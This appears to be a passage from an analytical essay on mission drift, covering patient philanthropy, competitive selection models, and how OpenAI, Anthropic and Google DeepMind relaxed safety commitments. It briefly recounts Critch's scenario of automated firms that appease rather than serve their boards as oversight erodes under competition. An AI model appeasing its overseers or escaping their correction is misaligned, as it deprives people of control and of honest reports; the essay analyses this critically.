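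The economist Philip Trammell (2020), in *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, examined how much a donor should spend now and how much to invest for later projects. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, describes a case in which waiting saves fewer lives. A donor with $10 billion could save at least 1.8 million lives today, at up to $5,500 each. After a century of growing at 7% a year, the fund would hold $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries had by then become as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save about 1.16 million lives.

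This result requires the cost of saving a life to rise by about 7.5% a year for a hundred years, slightly faster than the fund grows. If the cost rose by 6.5% a year, waiting would save about 60% more lives than giving now. Bouchard acknowledges that the comparison is highly sensitive to guesses about economic growth. Trammell replied that his argument implies only that giving at some later date, not necessarily in 100 years, is probably better than giving now. On his argument, this holds until patient funders provide a large share of the money.

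The deeper disagreement is about whose preferences count. Bouchard points out that poor people who received the $10 billion could invest it themselves, and that if they chose to spend it on food and medicine, they probably needed those more. Trammell's core assumption is that people give less weight to the future, or to their descendants, than a funder who cares about all of them equally would. Such a funder should be more patient than the recipients would like. A donor who rejects that assumption has much less reason to wait.

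Mission work may also attract funds, which the example leaves out. If each unit the steady spender puts into the mission brings in 0.75 units of new donations, its budget grows by nearly 6% a year, and it roughly matches growth first even if a charity that grows first is certain to keep its mission. If each unit brings in one unit, the steady spender also ends with 2,946, after spending another 2,033 along the way. A charity might manage this with informed donors, but probably not with donors who can't see its results. So the donors who make growth first financially attractive are also the least able to tell whether it has turned into drift.

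An organization that waits may be bad at the work when it begins. A meals charity that had cooked nothing for 50 years would have to learn to run kitchens while spending 29 times its original budget.

Finally, other funders respond. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest settings, the patient ones spend nothing early and the impatient ones spend nothing later. Suppose an impatient funder has 150 and wants three-quarters of all spending to happen this decade, while a patient funder has 50 and wants spending split equally between this decade and the next. Alone, the impatient funder would save about 37 for the next decade. Because it knows the patient funder will save, it spends all 150 now, and the patient funder's best response is to save its 50 for later. The impatient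 funder gets exactly the split it wanted, which Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage".

The patient funder's savings have therefore partly replaced money that someone else would have saved. Even so, patience can be very valuable to a small funder, because others already fund present needs. Trammell finds that the benefit of acting patiently, compared with acting on a higher discount rate, typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the initial money approaches zero.

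### Foundations that wait

American law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, much as the steady spender does. A foundation that earns more than it pays out can last indefinitely and never has to spend its capital. In the example, the 269 would count towards the mission only if somebody eventually spent it.

Trammell's results are relevant to such minimum payouts because, if a patient funder does best by spending nothing for years, a minimum forces it to give too early. But a minimum also protects the mission if the funder later abandons it. If the steady spender did so in year 50, it would already have given the mission 423, whereas a funder that put growth first would have given nothing by then.

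Bouchard cites the philosopher David Thorstad, who observes that most Western democracies prohibit patient philanthropy. Bouchard thinks the prohibition is sensible because it limits how much power foundations can accumulate. Trammell replies that he has allowed for a significant chance each year that a government seizes the money. In the worked example, seizure has the same effect as losing the mission, so an evaluator should add the two risks.

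Trammell helped develop a fund that puts the idea into practice. According to Inside Philanthropy (2021), it began with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with plans to raise $100 million. Trammell, who sat on its four-person management committee, expected it to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding".

At 7% a year, $1 million would take 68 years to become $100 million, so the fund planned to grow mainly through donations. It therefore competes with charities that need money today. If its donors would otherwise have given to those charities, the work that the charities didn't do counts against waiting. Bouchard also objects that donors could keep the money themselves until an emergency arose. But donors can die or change their minds, so a fund with a fixed purpose might be more reliable if someone can hold it to that purpose.

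### When rivals don't stop

A fund with its own endowment can stop growing when its trustees choose, but an organization that has to keep pace with rivals may never be able to stop safely. The fullest debate about this problem was first about space colonization and later about AI. The positions differ on whether the competition ever ends and whether organizations have to spend on the mission while it lasts.

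In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled settlers who travel to a star system, build up resources there, and launch more ships. Nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled system, so whoever arrives first gets it. After enough generations, the lineages that travel at the fastest speed they can sustain hold the frontier, whatever other settlers wanted. On average, only one of the ships launched from a frontier system founds a new colony. If more did, a lineage could give up some growth to travel faster and pull ahead. The race therefore uses up the surplus, much as free entry uses up the money for services in Rose-Ackerman's model.

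The model also gives a rule for when to stop reinvesting. A colony should reinvest everything while its capital grows at a rate *g* greater than γ, the rate at which the value of launching a ship falls with delay. Once *g* has fallen to γ, the colony should spend almost everything on ships. A charity can use the same rule, with *g* as its return on investment and γ as the yearly rise in the cost of helping people plus the yearly chance of losing the mission.

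In Hanson's model, however, the settlers spend their capital on more expansion. They will wait any length of time for an investment to pay off if its returns keep up with the frontier, but they never reach a point where they use their capital for anything else. Even those who fall behind rush to catch up if they keep their ancestors' preferences.

Hanson acknowledges that the model mostly leaves out coordination, property rights, and slower settlers who want different things. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. *Space races* questions how many rounds of colonization there would be. If ships can travel very long distances in one jump, there are only a few, and selection has less opportunity to change what settlers want.

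In 2012, Carl Shulman replied to the worry about colonization by arguing that the race to claim galaxies has an end. The universe is expanding, so only galaxies within some billions of light years are reachable. A civilization that wants to create happy lives can travel almost as fast as one that only wants to expand, and start creating them when no galaxies are left to claim. Its ships need to carry little more than the other civilization's do, beyond an instruction to make that switch. If the extra load slowed them by a trillionth, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind after ten billion light years. Shulman also argued that the instruction is much less likely to mutate than a gene, because computers can compare redundant copies and correct errors.

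This is the most favourable case for growth first, and it differs from a charity's situation in almost every respect. A charity can't store its mission in an error-correcting code. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2013 that a foundation has to hire people to expand, and that its values gradually move towards those of the people it can hire. Organizations that want growth for its own sake also expand more easily than those that want it as a means.

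Christiano nevertheless expected both problems to fade if people learned to build organizations or machines that reliably pursue long-term goals. Anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to survive and gather resources now, whatever their values. Selection would then favour patience rather than selfishness, so patient altruists would not necessarily lose out.

Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good*, objects that altruists are not the only patient people. Crawford uses the replicator equation, in which a group's share of the population grows in proportion to the gap between its own rate of spread and the average:

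dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here *xᵢ* is the share of group *i*, *fᵢ* is its rate of spread, and *f̄* is the population's average rate. Suppose patient altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while people who care little about the future spread at a rate of 1. The altruists reach about 60% in ten steps and eventually take over. If the population also includes fanatics who care about the future, starting at 0.2% and spreading at a rate of 1.8, the altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

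Crawford chose these rates as an illustration and doesn't think any group would plausibly keep such an advantage forever. The model still shows why patience is weak evidence of a good mission. An organization that reinvests everything because it wants to be large looks as patient as one that is saving for the poor.

### Missions that can't wait

Some missions lose their value if an organization puts them off. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined minds that hand over one task after another to specialized programs to stay competitive, until the economy thrives but nobody in it is conscious. In another scenario, minds survive but stop doing anything for enjoyment. If the mission is for the competitors themselves to have good lives, every year of joyless competition is a loss. Bostrom thought lasting control over this process would require a "singleton",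 a world order with a single top decision-making authority.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells a similar story about companies. Each firm adopts software that manages its staff, because firms that don't fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, and their boards can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them. Eventually the firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch's three versions of the story differ in which jobs the firms automate first and how the banks respond, but they end the same way. Nobody steers the process, since competition removes slower firms.

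Christiano objected that a company that really served its shareholders could automate just as fast and still give them the proceeds. Critch answered that the loss happens during automation. A board that meets regularly with its automated chief executive slows the company down, so each board gives up its meetings to keep pace, although all of them wish the others would keep theirs. Small errors then add up, so a system that is 99.99% faithful at each of a million steps retains almost nothing of the original aim.

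The story is speculation, but it identifies two kinds of spending that a growth-first strategy can't postpone. People have to eat during the competition, and somebody has to check that the organization still holds its mission. An organization that cuts oversight to grow raises its yearly risk of drift, which the strategy depends on keeping low.

In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith separates wasteful races from a harder problem. In a wasteful race, all the rivals would prefer to slow down, so an agreement can help. For example, two meals charities that dislike fundraising could share a fund drive. The harder problem is that some rivals might value growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls them "locusts" and imagines them burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. They have no reason to join an agreement, and anyone who wants to use the galaxy for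 something else can't copy them without destroying it.

A rival with good aims may also be at a disadvantage because it refuses to lie, needs to protect vulnerable people, or spends money on keeping its values stable. Carlsmith also suggests that selection favours organizations that once valued growth as a means but begin to value it for itself. Competition would then reward the goal displacement that Merton described. Restricting the competition might help, but Carlsmith warns that control strong enough to do this could become tyrannical or stop useful change. One commenter on the talk was more optimistic, guessing that there was perhaps an 80% chance that territory in space would be easier to defend than to attack, in which case patient settlers could keep what they had.

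| Position | Does the competition end? | Must mission spending happen while it lasts? |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Not at the frontier | It can wait, but its turn never comes |
| Shulman | Yes, when the reachable galaxies run out | No, a stored instruction is enough |
| Christiano | It need not, if patient altruists gain enough resources | No |
| Bostrom | Only if a single authority can end it | Yes, if the mission is for the competitors to live well |
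| Critch | Only if rivals agree to reduce the pressure | Yes, on people's basic needs and on oversight |
| Carlsmith | Only if someone restrains rivals that want growth for its own sake | Partly, because some values limit how an organization can compete |

The case for putting growth first is strongest when the competition will end and the mission can wait. A reserve for future famines comes close to meeting both conditions, because it can stop raising money once it is large enough, and the famines haven't happened yet. A charity that delivers meals meets neither condition. Its rivals will still be asking for donations in 50 years, and a meal delivered then won't help someone who is hungry now.

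### Signs of investment

A budget that grows 7% a year nearly doubles in ten years and nearly doubles again in the next ten. The financial case for waiting is therefore as strong in year 50 as in year 1, so even a sincere organization could keep postponing its mission forever. Three signs make it more likely that the growth is an investment in the mission.

The first is a spending date. If Southside announced that it would open ten kitchens by 2036 and halve its fundraising the same year, donors could check whether it did. An evaluator should look for earlier dates that the charity has let pass. One postponement may be prudent, but a date that the charity postpones every few years gives no more assurance than no date at all.

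A trigger set in advance is useful when nobody can predict when a need will arise. The patient fund's two conditions, a spike in need and a fall in funding, are sensible but leave the committee to decide what counts as either. A charity could instead promise to release a fifth of its reserve whenever more than 500 households have waited over a month for meals. Another trigger, based on Hanson's rule, is to start spending once the expected return no longer exceeds the rise in the cost of help plus the risk of losing the mission. Outsiders would find this harder to verify because the organization would be estimating its own risk of drift.

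Someone also has to be able to enforce the promise. The director who sets a date 30 years away will probably have retired by then, and successors whose pay and status depend on the size of the budget will have reasons to wait longer. The best enforcer is someone who gains nothing from growth, such as a donor with a right to reclaim the money, and the promise must legally bind the organization. The same signs apply to AI companies that say they must lead the field to make it safe.

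A funder can test a growth-first organization before the end. In the worked example, the organization has about 197 after ten years. Spending a tenth of that on the mission as a trial would cut its final budget by a tenth, from 2,946 to about 2,651, but the funder would learn 40 years early whether the organization could still do the work and was still willing to pay for it.

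## Judging AI companies that state the same mission

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the world's most capable AI systems, and all three say they do it for humanity. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's website: "Our mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity." In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The three companies therefore share a stated mission while competing for investors, customers, computing power and researchers.

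The companies have different legal structures. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a company that capped investors' returns. It has since turned that company into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' profits. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. A trust elects some of its directors, and the trust's members have no financial stake in the company.

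Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of large technology companies, Lévesque concludes that these differences have mattered little. AI is so expensive to train and run that each company has to keep raising money, and all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" when profit and mission conflict. Because this is a judgement about how the companies behave, finding drift also requires a record of what changed.

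### OpenAI's profit cap and mission statement

OpenAI's founders stated in its 2015 certificate of incorporation that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person", as quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*. When OpenAI later took on investors, it capped what they could earn. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that without a cap it might have an incentive to "capture value without bound" and so risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

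OpenAI no longer caps investors' profits, a limit it had described as a safeguard. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured and let investors own shares with uncapped profits. It completed the restructuring in October 2025. This is unusually clear evidence that funders can cause internal change, because the condition was attached to the money.

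After the restructuring, the original nonprofit held 26% of the company and Microsoft 27%, while employees and other investors owned the rest. Gioino says the nonprofit therefore gave up 74% of its control, but a company can divide votes differently from profits. Anthropic's founders, for example, have 50.1% of the votes in most shareholder decisions through a share that carries no right to profits.

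The best argument for calling the change adaptation is that OpenAI had expected since 2018 to need "substantial resources", and that its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has far more money to spend than before. At a valuation of $800 billion, roughly what OpenAI was worth in April 2026, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $208 billion. The foundation lists programmes in curing diseases, protection against AI's risks, and support for civil society. If it spends the money well, more could be achieved for the mission in total, even while the company achieves less for it per dollar.

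Changes in the wording of OpenAI's mission have attracted more attention than the cap. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the versions in the company's tax returns for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance AI to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and help the world build safe AI |
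| 2018 | Dropped its wish to share its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Made developing safe AI its own goal, where it had wanted to help the world do so |
| 2022 | Added that its AI "safely" benefits humanity |
| 2024 | Cut everything except a sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity |

OpenAI added the word "safely" in 2022, though it had mentioned safe AI from the start, so Gioino is wrong that the word appeared in every return before the last one. The returns contain six versions of the mission, which means it changed five times, one fewer than Gioino's title suggests.

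Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability who noticed the 2024 change, wrote that it signals a higher priority for profit than for safety. He also argued that the boards of the foundation and the company will be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither mission mentions it. The accountability argument is stronger, because the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose. The missing word is weak evidence of a new priority, because the remaining sentence is almost the same as the mission in the 2018 charter, and OpenAI explained that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". The removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more informative, because it matches a real change in what OpenAI owes its investors.

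### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried in its charter that the final stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety. It therefore promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

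*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's mission in April 2026 without repeating this promise. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, instead expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. He gave the need to keep learning in an unpredictable field as a general reason for changing positions, and said OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, but he didn't explain why he left out the earlier promise.

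Desmarais (2026) reported in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes beyond the evidence, because the charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026 and still included the promise to step aside. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would follow the charter or its new principles.

The promise was hard to enforce even before the 2026 principles, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival such as Anthropic was safety-conscious enough and close enough to success, and the charter gave nobody else the power to make it act. But the charter did set a condition for acting that outsiders could argue about, while the 2026 principles set none.

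### Anthropic's safety policy and share sale

Anthropic has also loosened a promise that would have held it back in a race. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The third version, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

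Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds the same position in the share filing. On his reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, describes the policy more generously. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, reports that he compares the company to a driver who could drive at 200 miles an hour but might choose 90, with the company using the spare capacity to build the model properly. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can slow down somewhat without falling behind.

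Whether the revision was drift depends on what Anthropic would have achieved by pausing alone. Dropping the promise did not harm the mission if rivals would have taken Anthropic's place, but it did considerable harm if Anthropic's example would have persuaded others to follow or prompted regulation. In either case, Anthropic's stated reason was competition, so the revision is direct evidence that rivalry changed a safety rule.

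In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), it raised $81.3 billion from the sale and another $26 billion privately, and was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. Its need for computing power largely explains why it wanted so much money. Mowshowitz estimates that before the sale Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power. He also reads the filing as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless its AI can help build better AI.

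At the market opening, Amodei said that an obsession with safety and public benefit had been part of Anthropic from the start. According to *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit, and its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. At the first-day price, 5% would be worth $87.5 billion. But the fund grows with the company, regardless of how the company's products affect the world, so an evaluator can't use the fund's size to measure mission output.

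Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the real test will come when public benefit "becomes costly". Anthropic doesn't fail that test just by selling shares, but the sale adds a large group of owners who can sell if the company passes up profits.

Google DeepMind had less to change, because its parent was a for-profit company throughout. The nearest equivalent came in February 2025, when Google dropped its 2018 promise not to pursue certain uses of AI, including weapons. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika defended the new principles by citing global competition for leadership in AI. All three companies have relaxed or left out an earlier commitment, and two gave competition as a reason.

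### The argument for staying at the frontier

The companies' main defence is that a developer has to build the most capable systems to influence how AI turns out. OpenAI says in its charter that it "must be on the cutting edge" because advocacy for good policy and safety would not be enough. By this argument, a company that falls behind loses access to the systems that most need studying, the attention of governments, and the chance to set an example that rivals copy. OpenAI has said that its best safety work came from working with its most capable models. Anthropic uses a version of this argument against pausing unilaterally.

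This is growth first with influence in place of money. It has the same weakness as other forms of that strategy, in that a company can always find a reason to wait before it uses what it has gained. It also differs in one respect that makes it harder to assess. A charity that invests its donations mostly leaves its rivals alone, whereas an AI company that advances the frontier gives them a reason to go faster. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted a company that put safety first more clearly. The schism between the two has since produced "a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models", in the view of Murgia (2026), in *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*

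Critics add that every company can justify competing by saying that the field would be more dangerous if it left the lead to the others, and they can't all be right. Kreps also expects pressure on safeguards. American companies have trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, and she wonders whether they will reconsider when customers can turn to Chinese models that refuse less. Staying at the frontier serves the mission only if a careful company reduces the risks from its rivals by more than it increases them by competing.

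There is some evidence that a company at the frontier can influence regulation. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. A company with no important products would probably have had less effect on either bill. But she also reports that companies came to see some regulation as inevitable and focused on making it as favourable to themselves as possible. Staff also say they had to push OpenAI away from its earlier resistance to regulation, so being at the frontier was not enough to make it use its influence for safety.

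Anthropic's dispute with the American government is a better test, because the company was quickly penalized for keeping to a limit. Desmarais recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the government unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. The government declared the company a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War, after which some users boycotted OpenAI's ChatGPT and moved to Claude.

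One funder therefore punished Anthropic for the refusal, while some customers rewarded it. Anthropic was worth about $800 billion that April, roughly as much as OpenAI, so the refusal had not stopped it from attracting capital. But this is one episode, and people who think a democratic government should decide how its army uses AI would not count the refusal as mission output.

### Dissent among the staff

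Employees can see much that investors can't. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be made safe enough for the public. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees with direct knowledge of the risks said they feared executives would choose profit over safety.

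OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it may hold back "even when it costs us". It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

Some of the dissent is public. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies supported a petition to pace the development of frontier AI. OpenAI fired three employees in October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an account they dispute.

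All this is good evidence of a serious internal dispute, but weaker evidence of drift. Satisfied employees rarely talk to reporters, and the models have become more dangerous, so a company could take as much care as it did in 2023 and still worry its staff far more. But many of these employees own shares and would lose money if their company slowed down, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss as self-interest. Employees have dissented at both companies, so the dissent doesn't show which has changed more.

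The companies also compete for staff. If the best researchers prefer careful companies, competition for staff favours the mission even when competition for capital does not. Curi reports that leading researchers are so scarce that some have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives have to prioritize safety and accept regulation to keep these researchers. After some researchers criticized a political group that favours the AI industry, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give it another $25 million.

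That preference is not reliable. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman in 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and they and Microsoft got him reinstated. *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, treats this as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments. It calls this "amoral drift", a term from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak law. But the staff may have believed that the board was wrong about what the mission required.

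### Why three companies can't settle the question

To apply the Price equation, an evaluator would need each company's mission output per dollar at two dates, and nobody has measured it. Even perfect figures for three companies would be weak evidence about selection, because if growth were unrelated to mission output, ranking the companies by each would still produce exactly opposite orders one time in six.

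The causes are also hard to separate. OpenAI's 2024 deal with investors combined growth with a change of structure. In the equation, the money would count towards selection, and any later fall in output per dollar would count towards internal change, even though one decision by funders produced both.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who provided capital | Microsoft and other investors, some on condition that it restructured | Investors, with $141 billion raised by October 2026 and $107 billion more in November | Alphabet |
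| What outsiders can see | The nonprofit's tax returns, the charter and published principles | The share filing and, from now on, regular accounts | The accounts of Alphabet as a whole |
| Commitment relaxed or left out | Cap on profits; promise to assist a safer rival | Promise to pause even if rivals didn't | Google's promise not to pursue certain uses |

Anthropic's founders set it up to be more careful than OpenAI, and investors valued it more highly than almost any other company in the world. This does not fit the simplest prediction, that competition deprives the company most concerned with safety of capital. There are three possible explanations, and the funding totals are consistent with all of them. Anthropic's reputation for safety may attract customers and researchers. Its products may simply sell well, regardless of its mission. Or investors may have backed it because they expected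 it to put growth first when growth and the mission conflicted.

No company in the table has left the field, partly because people choose the large survivors when they compare AI companies. Inflection AI was a public benefit corporation that trained its own leading models until March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses. Whether its departure raised or lowered the field's average depends on what it had been achieving for the mission, and a comparison of today's leaders leaves Inflection out. Anthropic's arrival is just as hard to classify. If OpenAI's most safety-minded people left to found it, then even if nobody changed their mind, OpenAI may have become less careful and the field as a whole more careful.

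Investors can see revenue every quarter but have no comparable figure for benefit to humanity. Basis Point Insight's opinion piece *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* dismisses AI companies' use of the public benefit corporation as "ethics-washing". Experts who spoke to Ortutay were more measured, but they thought Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A stock market listing helps somewhat by making companies disclose risks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) counts about 90 pages on risks in the roughly 300-page filing, including the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But companies describe risks at length partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would sacrifice for safety.

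Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, expects investors' questions to bring out more information once a company is public. In *Coming Soon*, a summary of her study, Lévesque (2026) agrees that securities law and activist shareholders offer new ways to hold companies to their promises, but she expects public listings to weaken the incentive to put the mission first. Both effects can occur together, because investors may sell when they learn that a company is giving up profit for safety, whereas the informed donors in the economic models may give more when they learn that a charity does good work.

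Five kinds of data would do most to decide the matter:

- **Mission output at two dates.** OpenAI has suggested a measure of its own, since it wrote that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress needs to increase. Evaluators could track how long each company's safeguards hold out against the same team of expert attackers, or count serious incidents per million hours of use. Spending on safety would be a poor substitute, for the same reason that overhead is a poor guide to a charity's efficiency.
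- **Every developer that has stated this mission since 2015.** The list would include those that closed, sold themselves or changed their goal, along with what each one spent. Without it, nobody can estimate selection.
- **The terms of each investment.** These would show which changes funders required and which the companies chose.
- **Decisions in which safety conflicted with revenue or a launch date.** Evaluators working inside the companies could record how each conflict ended and whether a rival had just released a stronger model. If companies gave way more often after such releases, competition would be the likely cause.
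- **Rivals' behaviour after a delay.** The frontier defence assumes that others would carry on at full speed if one company held back. When a company postpones a model for safety reasons, its rivals' release dates and safety testing over the following months would begin to show whether that is true.

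## Choosing funding rules and legal structures

A remedy for drift has to act on its cause. A stricter board at Northside, for example, won't stop donors from moving their money to Southside.

| Cause of drift | Remedy | Main cost | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funders can't see quality | Independent evaluation and random audits | Staff time; work that is hard to measure may lose money | Scores rise, but a fresh measure of mission output doesn't |
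| Money follows a count of output | A lottery among applicants that meet a quality standard | The best applicants may miss out | Nearly every applicant passes, including known weak ones |
| Rivals take each other's donors | A joint fund drive, or a limit or tax on fundraising | Less variety, and protection for existing members | Members run appeals outside the drive |
| Leaders can trade the mission away | A mission lock | Power for people whom nobody can easily remove | The owner replaces the mission's guardians after a dispute |
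| A program copies the wrong AI agents | Payment for the mission trait, tests of other traits, and limits on copying | Testing, and slower growth | A trait outside the payment rule gets worse, or copies appear without a recorded parent |

### Paying for information

Donors are unlikely to solve the first problem by themselves. In the model by Krasteva and Yildirim, each donor ignores how their own research benefits everyone else who gives. At the point where donors stop doing research, one more informed donor would change donors' total welfare by

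I·v_I′ + (M − I)·v_U′

Here *M* is the number of donors and *I* is the number who are informed. When one more person does the research, each informed donor gains v_I′ and each uninformed donor gains v_U′. Both gains are positive, so too few donors become informed.

The shortfall may be large. Niehaus reports in *Theory of Good Intentions* that only 3% of American donors claim to have compared how effective different charities are.

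Someone else could pay for the research. Giving Compass describes an experiment in which people with a hypothetical budget could buy data on charities' impact per dollar, or have a partner pay for it. The total amount spent was the same either way. When the partner paid, participants chose more efficient charities, and the average impact of their gifts was about 13% higher. If real donors responded as strongly, an evaluator could do more good by spending less than $130,000 to inform people giving $1 million than by donating that money. But people may behave differently with their own money.

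Ratings can also distort the work. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Outsourcing Cost of Impact Data Could Mean 13 Percent More Bang* warns that impact data may reward work that is easy to measure and discourage equally important work that isn't. A funder can reduce this risk by paying evaluators to look for results that the usual measure leaves out, such as home repairs when only new houses are counted.

Krasteva and Yildirim expect rating agencies to have a limited role because, in their model, gifts from uninformed donors cover charities' setup costs. If information were free and everyone used it, new charities couldn't afford to start. A funder could avoid this problem by paying some setup costs directly. Krasteva and Yildirim also suggest that the American tax authority may lower quality by approving more than 90% of applications for charity status. Two charities provide enough competition in their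 model, though they consider it too simple to give the right number for a real field. But a stricter entry test would also keep out newcomers with better methods.

### Random audits

Evaluating every organization each year is expensive. *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research* (Barnett, Zardo and Graves, 2018) tested a cheaper option by adding random audits to the bad-science model, in which new labs copy the labs that publish most and effort collapses.

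At regular intervals, auditors picked one lab at random from those that had published at least 50 papers and had never been audited. They closed it if its false-positive rate was in the worst third of all labs. Barnett and colleagues also assumed that an audit led the audited lab, the lab it had copied and the labs that had copied it to raise their effort by five points on the 100-point scale. They ran each version 500 times. Auditors checked 1.35% of papers unless the table shows a different rate.

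| Version | Runs that avoided the collapse |
|---|---|
| No audits | 0.2% |
| Standard audits | 71% |
| Auditors check 1.94% of papers | 95% |
| Auditors never close a lab | 90% |
| Labs raise effort by 1 point | 100% |
| Labs raise effort by 10 points | 9% |
| Labs don't raise effort | 0.4% |
| Labs with 25 papers are eligible | 40% |
| Labs start with an effort of 50, not 75 | 0% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the assumption that audits would lead other labs to raise their effort. When auditors closed bad labs but the others did not respond, effort collapsed almost as often as without audits. Raising effort by ten points was too much, because labs that did so published so much less that rivals displaced them. The simulation is therefore better evidence of what an audit must achieve than of whether real audits would achieve it. It also suggests that audits can prevent a decline but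 may not reverse one. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that real science may already be in the low-effort state and would then need far more audits.

Real auditors can't see a lab's false-positive rate, so Barnett and colleagues also tested audits that counted visible mistakes, such as reporting a different outcome from the one in the study's plan. They assumed that a quarter of false-positive papers contained such a mistake. Even so, false positives fell from 30.2 to 12.3 per 100 papers.

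Barnett and colleagues estimate that auditing 1.94% of the papers funded by America's National Institutes of Health would cost $15.9 million a year. This may be too high. They say one auditor could check ten papers a month, but their total is what the audits would cost if each paper took a month. At ten papers a month, the audits would cost about $1.6 million a year. Either amount is well under a thousandth of the agency's budget.

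Some funders have tried audits. Science Foundation Ireland introduced random checks of laboratory scientists' experimental details and data. *Improving quality of preclinical academic research through auditing*, a feasibility study, argues that any lab can claim to follow procedures that reduce bias, so the claims need to be verifiable. An auditor of the meals charities could visit a random sample of clients and ask whether they would have eaten without the delivery.

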